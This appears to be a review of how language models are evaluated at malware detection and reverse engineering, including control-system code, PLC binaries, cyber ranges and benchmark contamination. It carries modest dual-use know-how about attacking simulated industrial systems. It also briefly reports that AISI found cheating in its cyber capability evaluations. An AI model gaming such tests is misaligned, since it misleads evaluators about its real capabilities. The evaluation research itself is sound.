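| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2017 | 264 of 355 (74%) | 52 of 364 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 71 of 120 (59%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with further training | 2025 | 101 of 120 (84%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

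Llama 3.3 70B caught the largest share of the 2017 malware and was close to useless, because it flagged harmless programs almost as often.

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 14% of the benign programs in both sets, so the hard benign files did not raise its observed false-alarm rate. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 64% because it missed more of the new malware. The drivers may have been no harder for it than ordinary software, but with only 28 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%, and the test could easily have missed a real difference.

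Chawla and Prasad then trained Gemini further on 200 small files from the 2017 set. It caught many more of the 2025 samples but also raised two more false alarms. They report an F1 of 89.0% for this version. With more than four malware samples to each benign one, flagging all 148 files would have given 89.6%, so the F1 score can't show that the trained model is better than no model. The further training did help, though, since the MCC rose from 0.35 to 0.55.

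The drivers seem to have caused more trouble for XGBoost, a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on features of the 2017 files. It was 98.5% accurate on the old set and 74.3% on the new one. The percentages published for the new set imply that it flagged 24 of the 28 benign files, but the accompanying table of counts gives 4, apparently because two entries were swapped. If the percentages are right, the classifier had learned to recognise something that 2017 backdoors share with ordinary drivers.

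### Understanding the code or reacting to words

Codex described a file-deleting program as one that would open a backdoor on "the victim's machine", probably because the program had a few features common in malware. Judging real malware by such features often gives the right verdict, so a test that uses only malware can't show whether a model followed the code. Harmless programs with the same features serve as experimental controls, because judging them by those features gives the wrong verdict.

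Ryan and colleagues saw signs of such reactions when they asked the models which of 47 suspicious techniques each malicious package used. The models often mistook an ordinary network request for a "payload dropper", code that fetches and installs malware, and treated standard installation files as evidence of an attack. The researchers conclude that models "scan keywords instead of analyzing code". However, this part of the study included no harmless packages, so it shows only that the models mislabel ordinary code inside malware. The same habit plausibly causes their false alarms on harmless packages, but this is untested.

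The cleanest control for a malicious program is the same program without the harmful part. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers injected malicious code into open-source programs, such as the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and gave models the differences between versions. In one setting, GPT-5 mini had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.58, so it seldom mistook a clean change for an attack but missed about two in five of the injected ones. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the figures fell to 0.83 and 0.33. The model did about as badly on the archiving tool tar, so encryption may not be the reason for the drop.

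The software company Quesma hid backdoors in real programs for its BinaryAudit benchmark and included clean programs as a separate category. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), found 49% of the backdoors, and most models often flagged clean programs as having backdoors. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* gives the results for one clean program, a load balancer, which spreads web traffic over several servers. Eleven of fourteen models judged it clean in every run, Claude Opus 4.5 in a third of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in none.

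A model can also clear a harmless program for the wrong reason. When Zheng and colleagues added each app's name, version, declared components and signing details to the input, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed 83% of the false alarms instead of 48%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dismissed all of them. Evidence scores hardly improved, and for some models they fell, so the extra dismissals presumably came from the app's labels rather than a better reading of its code. Without information about which functions call which, all seven models dismissed fewer false alarms. That information can show, for example, that a suspicious-looking function that reads a user's contacts belongs to the address book.

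If the benign and malicious programs in a test differ in some irrelevant way, a model can sort them without understanding any of them. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, measured how large this problem can be. The study gave six models lists of the text, imported functions and other features found in 597 benign and 598 malicious programs, about half for Windows and half for Linux. The models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on malware and on benign programs) was 92.4% for Windows and 90.9% for Linux. A simple classifier that used no code, only the processor type, file size, packing, signature and a measure of the file's randomness, scored 93.6% and 88.8%. The processor type alone was enough for 86.9% and 84.3%, largely because the malware was mostly 32-bit and the benign software mostly 64-bit.

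The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Choi trained it on programs from the same collection and did not train the language models. On the 300 programs where the classifier was least confident, it got 71% right and the models got between 84% and 94%, so the models were using something beyond those five features. This doesn't show that the models were following the programs' behaviour, and Choi doesn't claim that they were.

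Harmless programs are just as useful for testing simpler tools. The study also tested a set of fixed detection rules, which flagged 40 of the 300 harmless Linux programs and none of the 298 malicious ones.

### Too easy and too familiar

Simple utilities, such as the directory lister and the MD5 hasher in the 2022 set, are a weak test of whether a model can recognise harmless code. They do nothing that looks suspicious, and so many versions are public that a model may recognise them without reading them. A false positive rate measured on such programs will be lower than the rate an analyst meets in practice. The Python study is open to the same criticism, because Ryan and colleagues chose the shortest benign packages of at least 20 lines, and none had more than 260. This was reasonable, since the malicious packages were also short and the models might otherwise have used length as a clue.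 But a package of a few dozen lines has little room for the network connections and file operations that cause false alarms. Choi likewise acknowledges that the benign programs in *MARS* don't adequately cover administrative tools.

Researchers can answer the objection by choosing difficult programs or writing new ones. Difficult programs include the drivers used by Microsoft and by Chawla and Prasad, although drivers from Windows Update are also public, and a model may have seen them in training. New programs, such as those that Spence and colleagues wrote for SRE-Bench, remove that risk. Besides malware, the benchmark covers games, network protocols, file-format parsers and firmware. Its programs are 30 to 470 times as long as those in earlier reverse-engineering benchmarks, so a model can't understand one at a glance. But SRE-Bench grades how well an agent understands a program and doesn't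 test whether it can tell if the program is malicious, so it doesn't measure a false positive rate.

Newly written harmless programs can bring back the problem that Choi found. If researchers write all the harmless programs and collect all the malware, a model may learn to tell the researchers' style from everyone else's. Researchers can avoid this by injecting harmful code into some copies of a program and leaving others clean, provided the injected code isn't recognisable by its style.

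Easy utilities are still modestly useful. If a model flags a directory lister as malware, the verdict is clearly wrong because the program's behaviour is so simple, and testers don't need a harder program, such as a driver, to expose the failure.

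## Why include control-system algorithms?

When Pearce and colleagues stripped their file-deleting program, Codex could still identify which function deleted files, even though the function's name had become `FUN_001012c9`. The function calls `opendir`, `readdir` and `remove` from a standard library on the computer. Stripping leaves those names in place because the program needs them to find the library's functions when it runs. Utilities and malware usually contain similar clues, since a program can't open a file or use a network without going through the operating system.

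A control algorithm calls far fewer library functions than the other kinds of program. It takes in numbers, does arithmetic on them and returns a number. The PID controller in the 2022 test set calls only one library function, which prints its results. To explain a stripped copy, a model has to recognise a formula from its multiplications and additions, and then find the formula's constants. Directory listers and backdoors don't test this ability much.

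Pearce and colleagues describe the class as algorithms "that could be used in" industrial control systems (ICS), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. This loose description covers six programs: two PID controllers, two filters that smooth or reshape a signal, one program that multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the results, and one that calculates a file's checksum. The checksum program has more in common with the MD5 hasher among the utilities than with a controller.

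### The formula and its constants

A PID controller keeps a measured quantity, such as the speed of a motor, close to a target. At each step *k* it calculates the error *e*(*k*), which is the target minus the measured value, and sets its output to

*u*(*k*) = Kp·*e*(*k*) + Ki·[*e*(1) + … + *e*(*k*)]·Δ*t* + Kd·[*e*(*k*) − *e*(*k*−1)]/Δ*t*.

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Δ*t* is the time between steps. Textbooks give the formula, but engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd for each machine, so an analyst has to get them from the program.

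In the 2022 example Kp is 0.7, Ki is 0.1, Kd is 0.2 and the time step is 1. A short loop runs the controller ten times with an error of 1 at each step. The stored "previous error" starts at 0, so the first two outputs are

*u*(1) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 1.0

*u*(2) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0.9.

The output falls because the last term responds only to changes in the error, and the error has stopped changing. From then on, the accumulated sum raises the output by 0.1 at every step, and the tenth output is 1.7.

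Pearce and colleagues asked about the program's purpose, its constants and its limits. They did not ask for its second output, which would have been a demanding question because a model would have had to find the three constants and the starting value as well as recognise a PID controller.

After compiling and decompiling, the whole calculation comes down to one line that adds three terms together. The last of them reads

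`((param_2 - fVar1) * param_4[4]) / param_1`

Here `param_2` holds the error, `fVar1` the previous error, `param_4[4]` the constant Kd and `param_1` the time step. The other two terms use similar placeholders for Kp, Ki and the accumulated sum. A reader without a background in control engineering would see only arithmetic, but a control engineer could probably recognise the pattern: a constant times the error, plus a constant times a running sum, plus a constant times a change divided by time.

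The constants survive too, but in another notation. Where the source code has 0.7, Ghidra prints `0x3f333333`, the hexadecimal form of the 32 bits that store the number. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give a power of two, and the other 23 give a fraction. In this case the sign is positive, the eight bits stand for 126, and the fraction is very nearly 0.4. The standard for such numbers subtracts 127 from the exponent and adds 1 to the fraction, so the value is

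1.4 × 2^(126 − 127) = 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Someone who mistook the same bits for a whole number would read 1,060,320,051.

### Codex's answers

Pearce and colleagues questioned Codex about four versions of this program, with its randomness set to zero.

| Question | Original source | Source with random names and values | Decompiled | Stripped, then decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is its purpose? | Right | Vague ("the value of a function") | Right | Wrong (prints a cubic polynomial) |
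| Which mathematical function does it contain? | Not asked | Wrong (linear regression) | Right | Wrong (the sine of an angle) |
| What are Kp, Ki and Kd? | Right | Right | Right, in hexadecimal | Wrong (0.1 for all three) |
| Does it have a wind-up guard? | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Does it limit its output? | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| True or false: it implements a PID controller | Not asked | Right | Right | Right |
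| True or false: it does not | Not asked | Right | Right | Right |

Codex's good answers in the third column depended partly on function names. That version still contained functions called `pid_init` and `pid_update`, so Codex could have learned the program's purpose from them. After stripping removed those names, Codex got five of the seven questions wrong, although the arithmetic and constants were still there. Codex could also copy `0x3f333333` into an answer without understanding it, while an engineer would have had to convert the number.

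Codex showed some ability to follow values through code. The constants usually appear in the order Kp, Ki, Kd, so a model could match values to constants by position alone. When the researchers changed the order in the function that stores them, Codex still gave each constant its correct value.

Codex's worst answers in practical terms concerned the wind-up guard. If a machine cannot respond fully, for example because a valve is already wide open, the error persists and its accumulated sum keeps growing, so the controller may overshoot badly when conditions change. A wind-up guard prevents this by capping the sum. The program has no such guard, but Codex said it did for three versions, and for the stripped version it invented a limit on the output. An engineer who believed these answers would think the program had a protection that it lacks.

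### Why "True" was weak evidence

Codex answered both true/false questions about the stripped code correctly, which looks like a success among failures. Pearce and colleagues call the pair of questions noteworthy and say the negative form further validated the result. Codex answered "false" to the statement that the program was not a PID controller, so it wasn't simply answering "true" to every statement.

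But both statements contain the words "PID controller". An analyst with an unknown binary wouldn't know to mention one, and when the researchers didn't mention it in the question, Codex suggested a polynomial and a sine. Codex may have recognised the formula once the question included the term. Or it may have accepted that any program was a PID controller whenever the question mentioned one, and it would still have got both forms right.

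One can tell these explanations apart by asking the same thing about a program that is not a PID controller. The main quiz did this, since it put every statement to every program. The published counts for the directory lister cover five versions of its code, with ten answers per version to each form of a statement. Codex got only 19 of 100 answers right on whether the directory lister implements "a PID controller", and 3 of 20 on the stripped version. It therefore usually took the directory lister for a PID controller too, so its "True" about the real controller is very little evidence that it understood the code.

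Codex's accuracy depended heavily on the wording. When the statement spelled the name out as "a classic Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) controller", Codex got 68 of 100 answers right on the same directory lister.

Another of the study's experiments fits this reading. The researchers made 110 versions of the PID source code, replacing anywhere from none to all of its names and values with random ones. As the randomising increased, Codex got worse at stating the program's purpose, but its average true/false accuracy showed no clear trend. A model that based its true/false answers mainly on names in the code should have got worse at both. Codex may have relied on the code's structure, which randomising doesn't change. Given the directory lister, it seems more likely that its answers depended heavily on the question.

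### Who needs to read control code

Factories and utilities often run old controllers whose documentation is missing or out of date. Pearce and colleagues describe equipment whose settings and logic several operators have changed over the years without recording every change. To repair such a controller or move its logic to a newer device, an engineer needs the formula and constants it currently uses. Recovering an equation from a compiled program is very hard, even though compiling it is easy.

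Investigators need the same information after a suspected attack. They may want to know whether a controller is still running the logic its engineers approved. If the records give Ki as 0.1 and the controller has another value, somebody changed it, though it could have been an undocumented repair. *PLC-BinX* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers rarely leave their source code behind, so the program on the controller may be the only record of what the controller was doing. The paper cites Stuxnet, malware that altered the logic of Siemens controllers to manipulate centrifuges and hid the abnormal behaviour from the operators.

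Stuxnet also shows why this knowledge is dual-use, since a saboteur who understands how a process is controlled is better placed to disrupt it. ICSREF is an earlier tool for reverse engineering controller programs, and Jia and colleagues say its developers demonstrated uses in both attack and defence. In 2019, it could already extract PID constants from one maker's binaries without a language model.

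A textbook PID routine with made-up constants is safe to test on because explaining it reveals nothing about any real site. It's also easy to obtain, whereas companies that run critical infrastructure are reluctant to share their control programs. It's unclear how well a model's performance on the routine predicts its performance on those programs.

### How real controller programs differ

Most industrial control logic runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that continuously repeat a cycle of reading sensors, running the control program and sending commands to motors, valves and pumps. Engineers usually write the program in a specialised language such as Structured Text, which resembles Pascal, or ladder logic, which resembles a wiring diagram.

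Pearce and colleagues justify testing C code by saying that control-system programs are typically written in C or compiled to C from a higher-level form. This is accurate for OpenPLC, an open-source system that translates the engineer's program into C and then compiles it. The widely used commercial system CODESYS packages its output in its own container format, which has no standard header that a disassembler could use to find where the code begins, so Ghidra and similar tools can't open the file in the ordinary way.

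Different compilers can turn the same formula into very different code. *PLC-Bin2Src* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares how three compilers translate a function consisting of a single formula, ln(√(*x*² − 1) + *x*). OpenPLC turns the square root and the logarithm into calls to functions whose names include `SQRT` and `LN`. CODESYS uses the processor's own square-root instruction and calls the logarithm indirectly, through an address held in memory. GEB calls its own mathematical functions and inserts an unrelated call. A model that could recover the formula from one version might fail on another.

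Researchers long lacked a large public collection of PLC binaries on which to measure any of this. Achamyeleh, Yu and colleagues (2025) released one, PLC-BEAD, in *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap*. They took 729 Structured Text programs, mainly from an open-source automation library, and compiled them with CODESYS, GEB and two versions of OpenPLC. Some programs would not compile on every system, which left 2,431 binaries. They sorted the programs by hand into 22 categories, such as timing, mathematics and networking, and included the source code so that others could check an analysis against it.

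They also trained a neural network, PLCEmbed, to classify the binaries from their raw bytes. It identified the compiler 93% of the time and the program's category about 42% of the time. Identifying the compiler is useful to an investigator because some compilers have known flaws, but identifying the category is closer to the reverse engineering that the 2022 study tested.

It also turned out to be fragile. Each program in PLC-BEAD has up to four binaries, and the two OpenPLC versions produce very similar ones. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier can succeed by recognising a program it has already seen. When Jia and colleagues retested PLCEmbed for *PLC-BinX*, they kept all of a program's binaries in the same set.

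| System | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PLCEmbed, original test | Choose one of 22 categories | About 42% right |
| PLCEmbed, retested on unseen programs | Choose one of 22 categories | 11.9% right |
| PLC-BinX, on unseen programs | Choose one of 22 categories | 49.4% right |
| PLC-Bin2Src | Find the matching source file | 95.9% ranked first |

When retested, PLCEmbed scored slightly below the 12.9% it would have got by always answering "time and date", the most common category. The researchers who retested it were promoting a competing system, so an independent test would be useful, but the drop is large and their explanation for it is convincing.

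PLC-BinX does much better than PLCEmbed, probably in large part because it first recovers each function's instructions and structure instead of reading raw bytes. It also classifies only the control logic, which averages two or three functions per PLC binary, among roughly 400 to 1,200 added by the compiler and its libraries. The same classifier chose the right category 7.8% of the time when given only the added functions and 47.5% when given both kinds. Leaving the added functions out improved on the 47.5% by less than two percentage points. The 2022 PID program had no comparable set of functions to search through, so it tested whether a model could explain a control algorithm but not whether it could find one.

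Even so, PLC-BinX classified only half of the programs correctly. It recognised 64% of the control modules, 26% of the signal-processing routines and 16% of the arithmetic functions. It did worst on CODESYS binaries, at 38%, although it identified the compiler without error. Identifying a binary's category also falls well short of recovering its formula, let alone its constants.

PLC-Bin2Src scored 95.9% on 2,358 of the binaries, but its task was easier. It ranks between 482 and 640 known source files by their similarity to a binary, and the correct file is always among them. This is useful for checking whether a controller contains a known library function, but it would not help with logic that an engineer or attacker had written for one plant.

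Both systems also find the control logic by using function names or similar clues that the compilers leave in these binaries. Matching on names alone put the correct source file first 81.9% of the time. In one case where PLC-Bin2Src recovered no name, it ranked the correct file 305th. Its developers leave the handling of deliberately stripped binaries for future work. In this respect, the stripped PID routine from 2022 was harder than many real PLC binaries, even though it was far smaller and in a standard format.

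None of the three PLC studies tested a general-purpose language model, so they don't show how well Codex's successors would do on these files. SRE-Bench includes firmware, but firmware is a broader category than PLC logic. A good score on a PID routine in C therefore shows that a model can recognise the mathematics once someone has found it and put it into readable form.

### From reading an algorithm to attacking a plant

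Recognising a control algorithm does not show that a model could attack an industrial plant, because the algorithm describes how an output responds to an error without identifying the machine it controls, the safety systems around that machine or a way into the network. Evaluators who want to measure a model's ability to carry out attacks test it directly in simulations called cyber ranges.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a cyber range with a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and completed at most three.

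In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range, called "Cooling Tower". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

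Weeks later, in May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all of "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The simulated networks are also small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about any single result. Still, since May 2026, "Cooling Tower" has no longer been evidence that models can't complete an attack on a simulated control system.

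The range tests a whole chain of actions, so a completed run doesn't measure how well the model reads control code. A competition run by the industrial security company Dragos in October 2025 came closer to testing analysis, because its 34 challenges included examining binaries, recorded network traffic and system logs from industrial settings. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers' agent, CAI, solved 32 of the challenges and finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams, after holding first place between the seventh and eighth hours.

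The researchers who reported this result work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave the agent minimal hints. The team also used every official hint, which lost it points. However, the team stopped the agent after 24 of the 48 hours. One of the two challenges the agent missed was a binary worth 1,000 points, the most for any challenge, and only the top three teams solved it.

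## Why include real malware, and why old samples?

People who write malware often want whoever finds it to misunderstand it, whereas a directory lister or a PID controller isn't written to mislead anyone. Such deliberate deception is hard to imitate in a program written for a test.

A sabotage tool from 2005 called fast16 shows how well this can work. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was undocumented until SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described it in April 2026. Its main file looks like an ordinary Windows service but contains encrypted scripts and a driver that most human analysts at first took for a rootkit. The driver actually uses 101 rules to find and alter code in other programs, so that engineering software produces wrong calculations.

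Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of a SentinelLABS article from July 2026, describes early attempts to have five models analyse fast16 on their own. At best, models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 concluded that it was a rootkit and got no further. A toy program has no hidden second purpose, so it couldn't have exposed this mistake.

Real malware may also come with an independent analysis that evaluators can use as an answer key. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a test of Project Ire, the agent from Microsoft's detection tests, on a variant of a Windows backdoor that the security company Acronis had recently documented. Without hints, the agent described how the backdoor installs itself, how it formats its messages and which commands it accepts, and Microsoft found that this matched Acronis's account. A published analysis is a better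 key than the automatic labels Pearce and colleagues used for their five malware programs. Acronis's analysis was still an imperfect key, because Microsoft's copy was not among the files Acronis had listed and might have differed in some details.

When no such analysis exists, researchers have to check a model's claims by hand. *Malaika* (2026) did this for one sample of GolfSpy, a family of Android spyware. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, found the main surveillance behaviours, but only 8 of its 17 claims about the attackers' techniques were correct. The researchers' own agent also made 8 correct claims, but only 3 wrong ones. Most of Claude Code's errors were misreadings of something real in the code. For example, it mistook the app's request for dangerous permissions for an attempt to become the device's administrator. Although the verdict "spyware" was correct, someone cleaning an infected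 phone would waste time looking for administrator rights that the spyware never had.

### The argument for old samples

Researchers who want real malware also have to decide how recent it should be. There is a case for using old samples if they are already public, analysts have documented them, and the systems they attacked have since been patched. Evaluators can then reliably check a model's answers against existing analyses, while the test gives attackers almost nothing they can use.

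Much malware is already public. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched about 120,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, chosen because their popularity looked artificial, and confirmed 564 previously unknown malicious ones. It set aside another 487 whose descriptions said they were for penetration testing, security research or collecting malware. Testing a model on code from such a repository doesn't release anything new. But evaluators may gather scattered files, repair those that no longer compile and label what each one does. That work can make old malware easier to use, so it needs its own justification if the evaluators plan to publish it.

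Old malware is sometimes undocumented, as fast16 shows, and its labels are sometimes wrong. An earlier tool had identified 870 GitHub repositories in Java, PHP and Go as potentially malicious. Zhao and colleagues kept only 298 of them, after discarding those that were no longer accessible, belonged to no known malware family, or turned out on inspection to be mislabelled or otherwise unsuitable.

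However, the better the published analysis of a sample, the more of the answer a model can supply from memory. A model trained on reports about a famous piece of malware may recognise it from one distinctive string and repeat what analysts wrote. Evaluators could easily confirm that the answer was correct, but it wouldn't show that the model had followed the code.

Evaluators can measure part of this problem by withholding the evidence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests agents on BOTS v1, an old public dataset for security investigations, and includes runs without tools or without context. A model that still answers correctly must be relying on memory, general knowledge or luck. A malware test could do the same by giving the model only the sample's name or file hash. This would miss cases where the model can recall the rest of a sample only after it is given a few lines of the code.

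The claim that old malware is harmless because its targets have been patched is the weakest of the three. Patches remove flaws, and much malware doesn't need a flaw to work. The file-deleting program that Pearce and colleagues wrote would work on any computer where somebody ran it with enough permissions, because operating systems allow programs to delete files. Ransomware likewise needs only to read and write files. Patches help against malware that breaks in or spreads through a particular flaw, but only on computers that have received them, and some old controllers in factories and utilities may never be updated.

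Old code can also still run. Pearce and colleagues compiled all five of their malware programs for the 2022 study. Attackers reuse what has worked. Zhao and colleagues started with 8,200 malicious Python and JavaScript packages. They removed near-duplicates, because repeated templates would have distorted their results, and packages that nobody had reviewed, which left 6,626. Documenting one version of a program doesn't protect people from the next. Acronis had already published an analysis of the LOTUSLITE family when Microsoft examined a variant of it, but most major security products still didn't flag that variant.

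Testing on an old sample adds little risk if the sample is easy to obtain, its workings are already well explained, and the evaluators don't publish an improved version. But a model is also most likely to remember samples like these.

### Source code, binaries, recordings and imitations

Evaluators can test a model on published malware source code, as Pearce and colleagues did, or on live binaries, which are working copies of the malware. They can also run the malware once and test the model on a recording of what happened, or write harmless imitations called implants, as Spence and colleagues did for SRE-Bench.

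| Material | Realism | Quality of the answer key | Risk of contamination | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | Attackers' own code, but easier to read than what analysts usually receive | Good if experts have checked it; public labels can be wrong | High, since models train on public code | Moderate; someone has to build it, but it is easy to change |
| Live binaries | Highest | Depends on a careful expert analysis | High for famous samples, low for new ones | Highest; they are ready to run |
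| Recorded reports | Real behaviour, seen second-hand | Good for what the recording contains | Moderate; a report may name the malware family | Low; there is nothing to run |
| Purpose-built implants | Depends on the authors' skill at imitation | Best, since the authors know what they wrote | Low until somebody publishes them | Low if the harmless design works |

These ratings are judgements about typical cases. Packing, for example, affects the first three rows differently. A live binary may be packed, published source code normally isn't, and a recording avoids much of the problem because it shows the program's behaviour. But some malware can evade a sandbox (Kekatos et al., 2026, *From Sandbox to Enforcement*), which may make the recording misleading.

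Implants give researchers the most control, but a task can still be unclear even with a perfect answer key. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how they would grade malware cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's single-attempt success rate rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

### CyberSOCEval: questions about recorded malware

Recorded reports let researchers use common, recent malware and share the test without sharing anything that runs. CyberSOCEval, which Meta and CrowdStrike released in September 2025, does this on the largest scale of the tests described here. Deason and colleagues chose public malware that was widespread in attacks on businesses using Windows. It falls into five categories:

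- "killers", which disable security software
- ransomware
- Remcos, a family of programs that give attackers remote access
- infostealers, which collect passwords and other sensitive data
- "unhooking" malware, which interferes with the hooks that security software uses to monitor programs

CrowdStrike's sandbox used a 32-bit version of Windows 7, an operating system from 2009. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B drafted the 609 questions, instructed to act as an experienced security analyst writing hard interview questions. It wrote questions on up to eight topics per report, and a second model call rejected invalid ones before human experts reviewed the rest.

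The first published scores ranged from about 15% to 28%. Researchers at Microsoft then found a bug in the benchmark's code. After Deason and colleagues fixed it in October 2025, the scores ranged from about 23% to 34%. The old figures still appear in the revised paper's overview and in SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critique of security benchmarks.

Even the corrected scores look low, partly because one misjudged option costs a model the whole question. Suppose that a question has nine options, as the benchmark's own calculation of random guessing assumes, and that a model judges each option correctly with probability *q*. If its mistakes are independent,

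score = *q*⁹.

Scores of 23% and 34% then correspond to judging about 85% and 89% of the individual options correctly. Those rates are high partly because most options are wrong. According to the published distribution of answers, a model that rejected every option would judge about 74% of them correctly and score zero. Random guessing scores between 0.63% and 4.3%, depending on the strategy, so the models did get useful information from somewhere, but they couldn't be trusted to give a complete and correct answer.

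Some of that information may not have come from interpreting the malware's behaviour. Many reports were too long for models with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so Deason and colleagues also made shortened versions. Shortening them had little effect on the scores. The shortened reports keep the list of processes, but also the sandbox's verdict, the malware family's name and a list of recognised attack techniques. A model could use the name "Remcos" to recall what that family usually does. The study doesn't show how often this happened, but repeating the test without these labels would help to find out.

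Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained less than they usually do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained them to reason about security, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also acknowledge that using Llama to write the questions could have favoured Meta's own models.

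SentinelLABS objects that the test supplies both the question and the evidence, so the model, unlike an investigator, never has to work out what to look for or when to ask for more. SentinelLABS also says that this and three other security benchmarks use well-known material that almost certainly overlaps with training data, and that such benchmarks rarely check for contamination systematically. Since every report comes from malware, the benchmark can't measure false positives.

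There are few later results. *CT0* (2026), which presents models for cybersecurity work, reports scores between 17.2% and 25.7% for its own set-ups on 478 of the 609 questions. A base version of the general-purpose model Qwen scored 20.3%. The best set-up allowed a limited amount of thinking before the final answer and scored five percentage points higher than the comparable set-up without it. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware questions because even the shortened prompts, at about 32,000 tokens, were too long for models trained on inputs of 8,000.

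These results don't cover the strongest models of 2026, so we can't tell from them how much room for improvement remains. Deason and colleagues had not tested Claude 4 or GPT-5 either.

### Packages from before and after the cut-off

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on malware that appeared before its training with those on later malware. Zhao and colleagues did this for MalTotal, their system for detecting malicious code in open-source software. MalTotal finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or send data over a network. It then works backwards from each call to collect the code that affects it, and a language model judges whether that code is malicious.

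The older packages in the comparison all dated from before May 2024. The newer group was 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Both language models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, were already public by then, so their original training data could not have included those packages.

| Model | Language | Recall, older | Recall, newer | F1, older | F1, newer |
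|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 96.9% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | Python | 97.0% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 89.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that contamination may have given the models a slight advantage on older packages but doesn't undermine their results. The figures mostly support this conclusion. With 130 new packages per language, chance alone could shift recall by four or five percentage points. Only GPT-4o's six-point fall on Python is clearly larger than that, and DeepSeek-V3's recall on JavaScript rose.

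Recall is a safer guide here than F1, because the description of the test mentions no newly collected benign packages.

The comparison can't isolate memorization as the cause of any difference in a model's results. The older and newer packages came from different collections, and attackers' methods may have changed in the meantime. A model might catch fewer new packages because it had memorized the old ones or because the new ones were harder. New packages can also contain old code. If an attacker reuses a familiar template, a model that has memorized it would do well on both groups. Some of the older packages may not have been in the training data. Zhao and colleagues know that those packages came out before the models did, but they don't know what the models' developers included.

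The small effect may also be specific to this task. In MalTotal, models judge whether a short piece of readable source code is malicious. General knowledge of suspicious patterns is often enough for that, so recalling a particular package adds little. Memory should matter more when a model must explain what a famous binary does, because a published article may contain the whole answer. MalTotal's result is therefore much more reassuring about detecting malicious packages in source form than about explaining well-known malware.

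### Malware that a model hasn't seen

Even without contamination, a score on old malware can overstate how well a model will handle new malware. *EXE-Bench* (2026) criticises evaluations of Windows malware detectors for measuring accuracy on a single test set, when the software that detectors face keeps changing, a problem known as concept drift. Concept drift may affect language models too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more of the newer malware in Chawla and Prasad's tests.

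Old source code also lacks most of the protection that analysts find in current binaries. Spence and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on programs with and without such protection. In a single attempt, it succeeded on 63.5% of the unprotected programs and on 43.8% to 50.0% of the protected ones, depending on the protection method. Each of the eight methods covered only 16 programs, so the differences between them mean little, but the success rate was lower for all eight than for the unprotected programs. A model that reads clean source code well may still fail on a protected binary if it can't first recover the code.

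SentinelLABS later turned its investigation of fast16 into a benchmark with eight stages, each introducing new evidence. The model works in a sandbox without internet access and has to tie every claim to specific places in the files. It doesn't see published accounts of fast16 until the sixth stage. According to Red Sky Alliance, GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but didn't finish. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the benchmark in all three of its runs.

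By then the first public description was about three months old, so some of it could have been in Sol's training data. But one of Sol's mistakes suggests that it wasn't just repeating that description. After finding that some of fast16's rules also matched two unrelated programs, Sol proposed that fast16 might be a general compatibility tool, not a sabotage tool. It would have had little reason to suggest this if it were only repeating the published account. Sol then checked whether the matches would produce a meaningful series of changes. They did in the engineering software that fast16 targets but produced only fragments in the other two programs, so Sol withdrew the idea.

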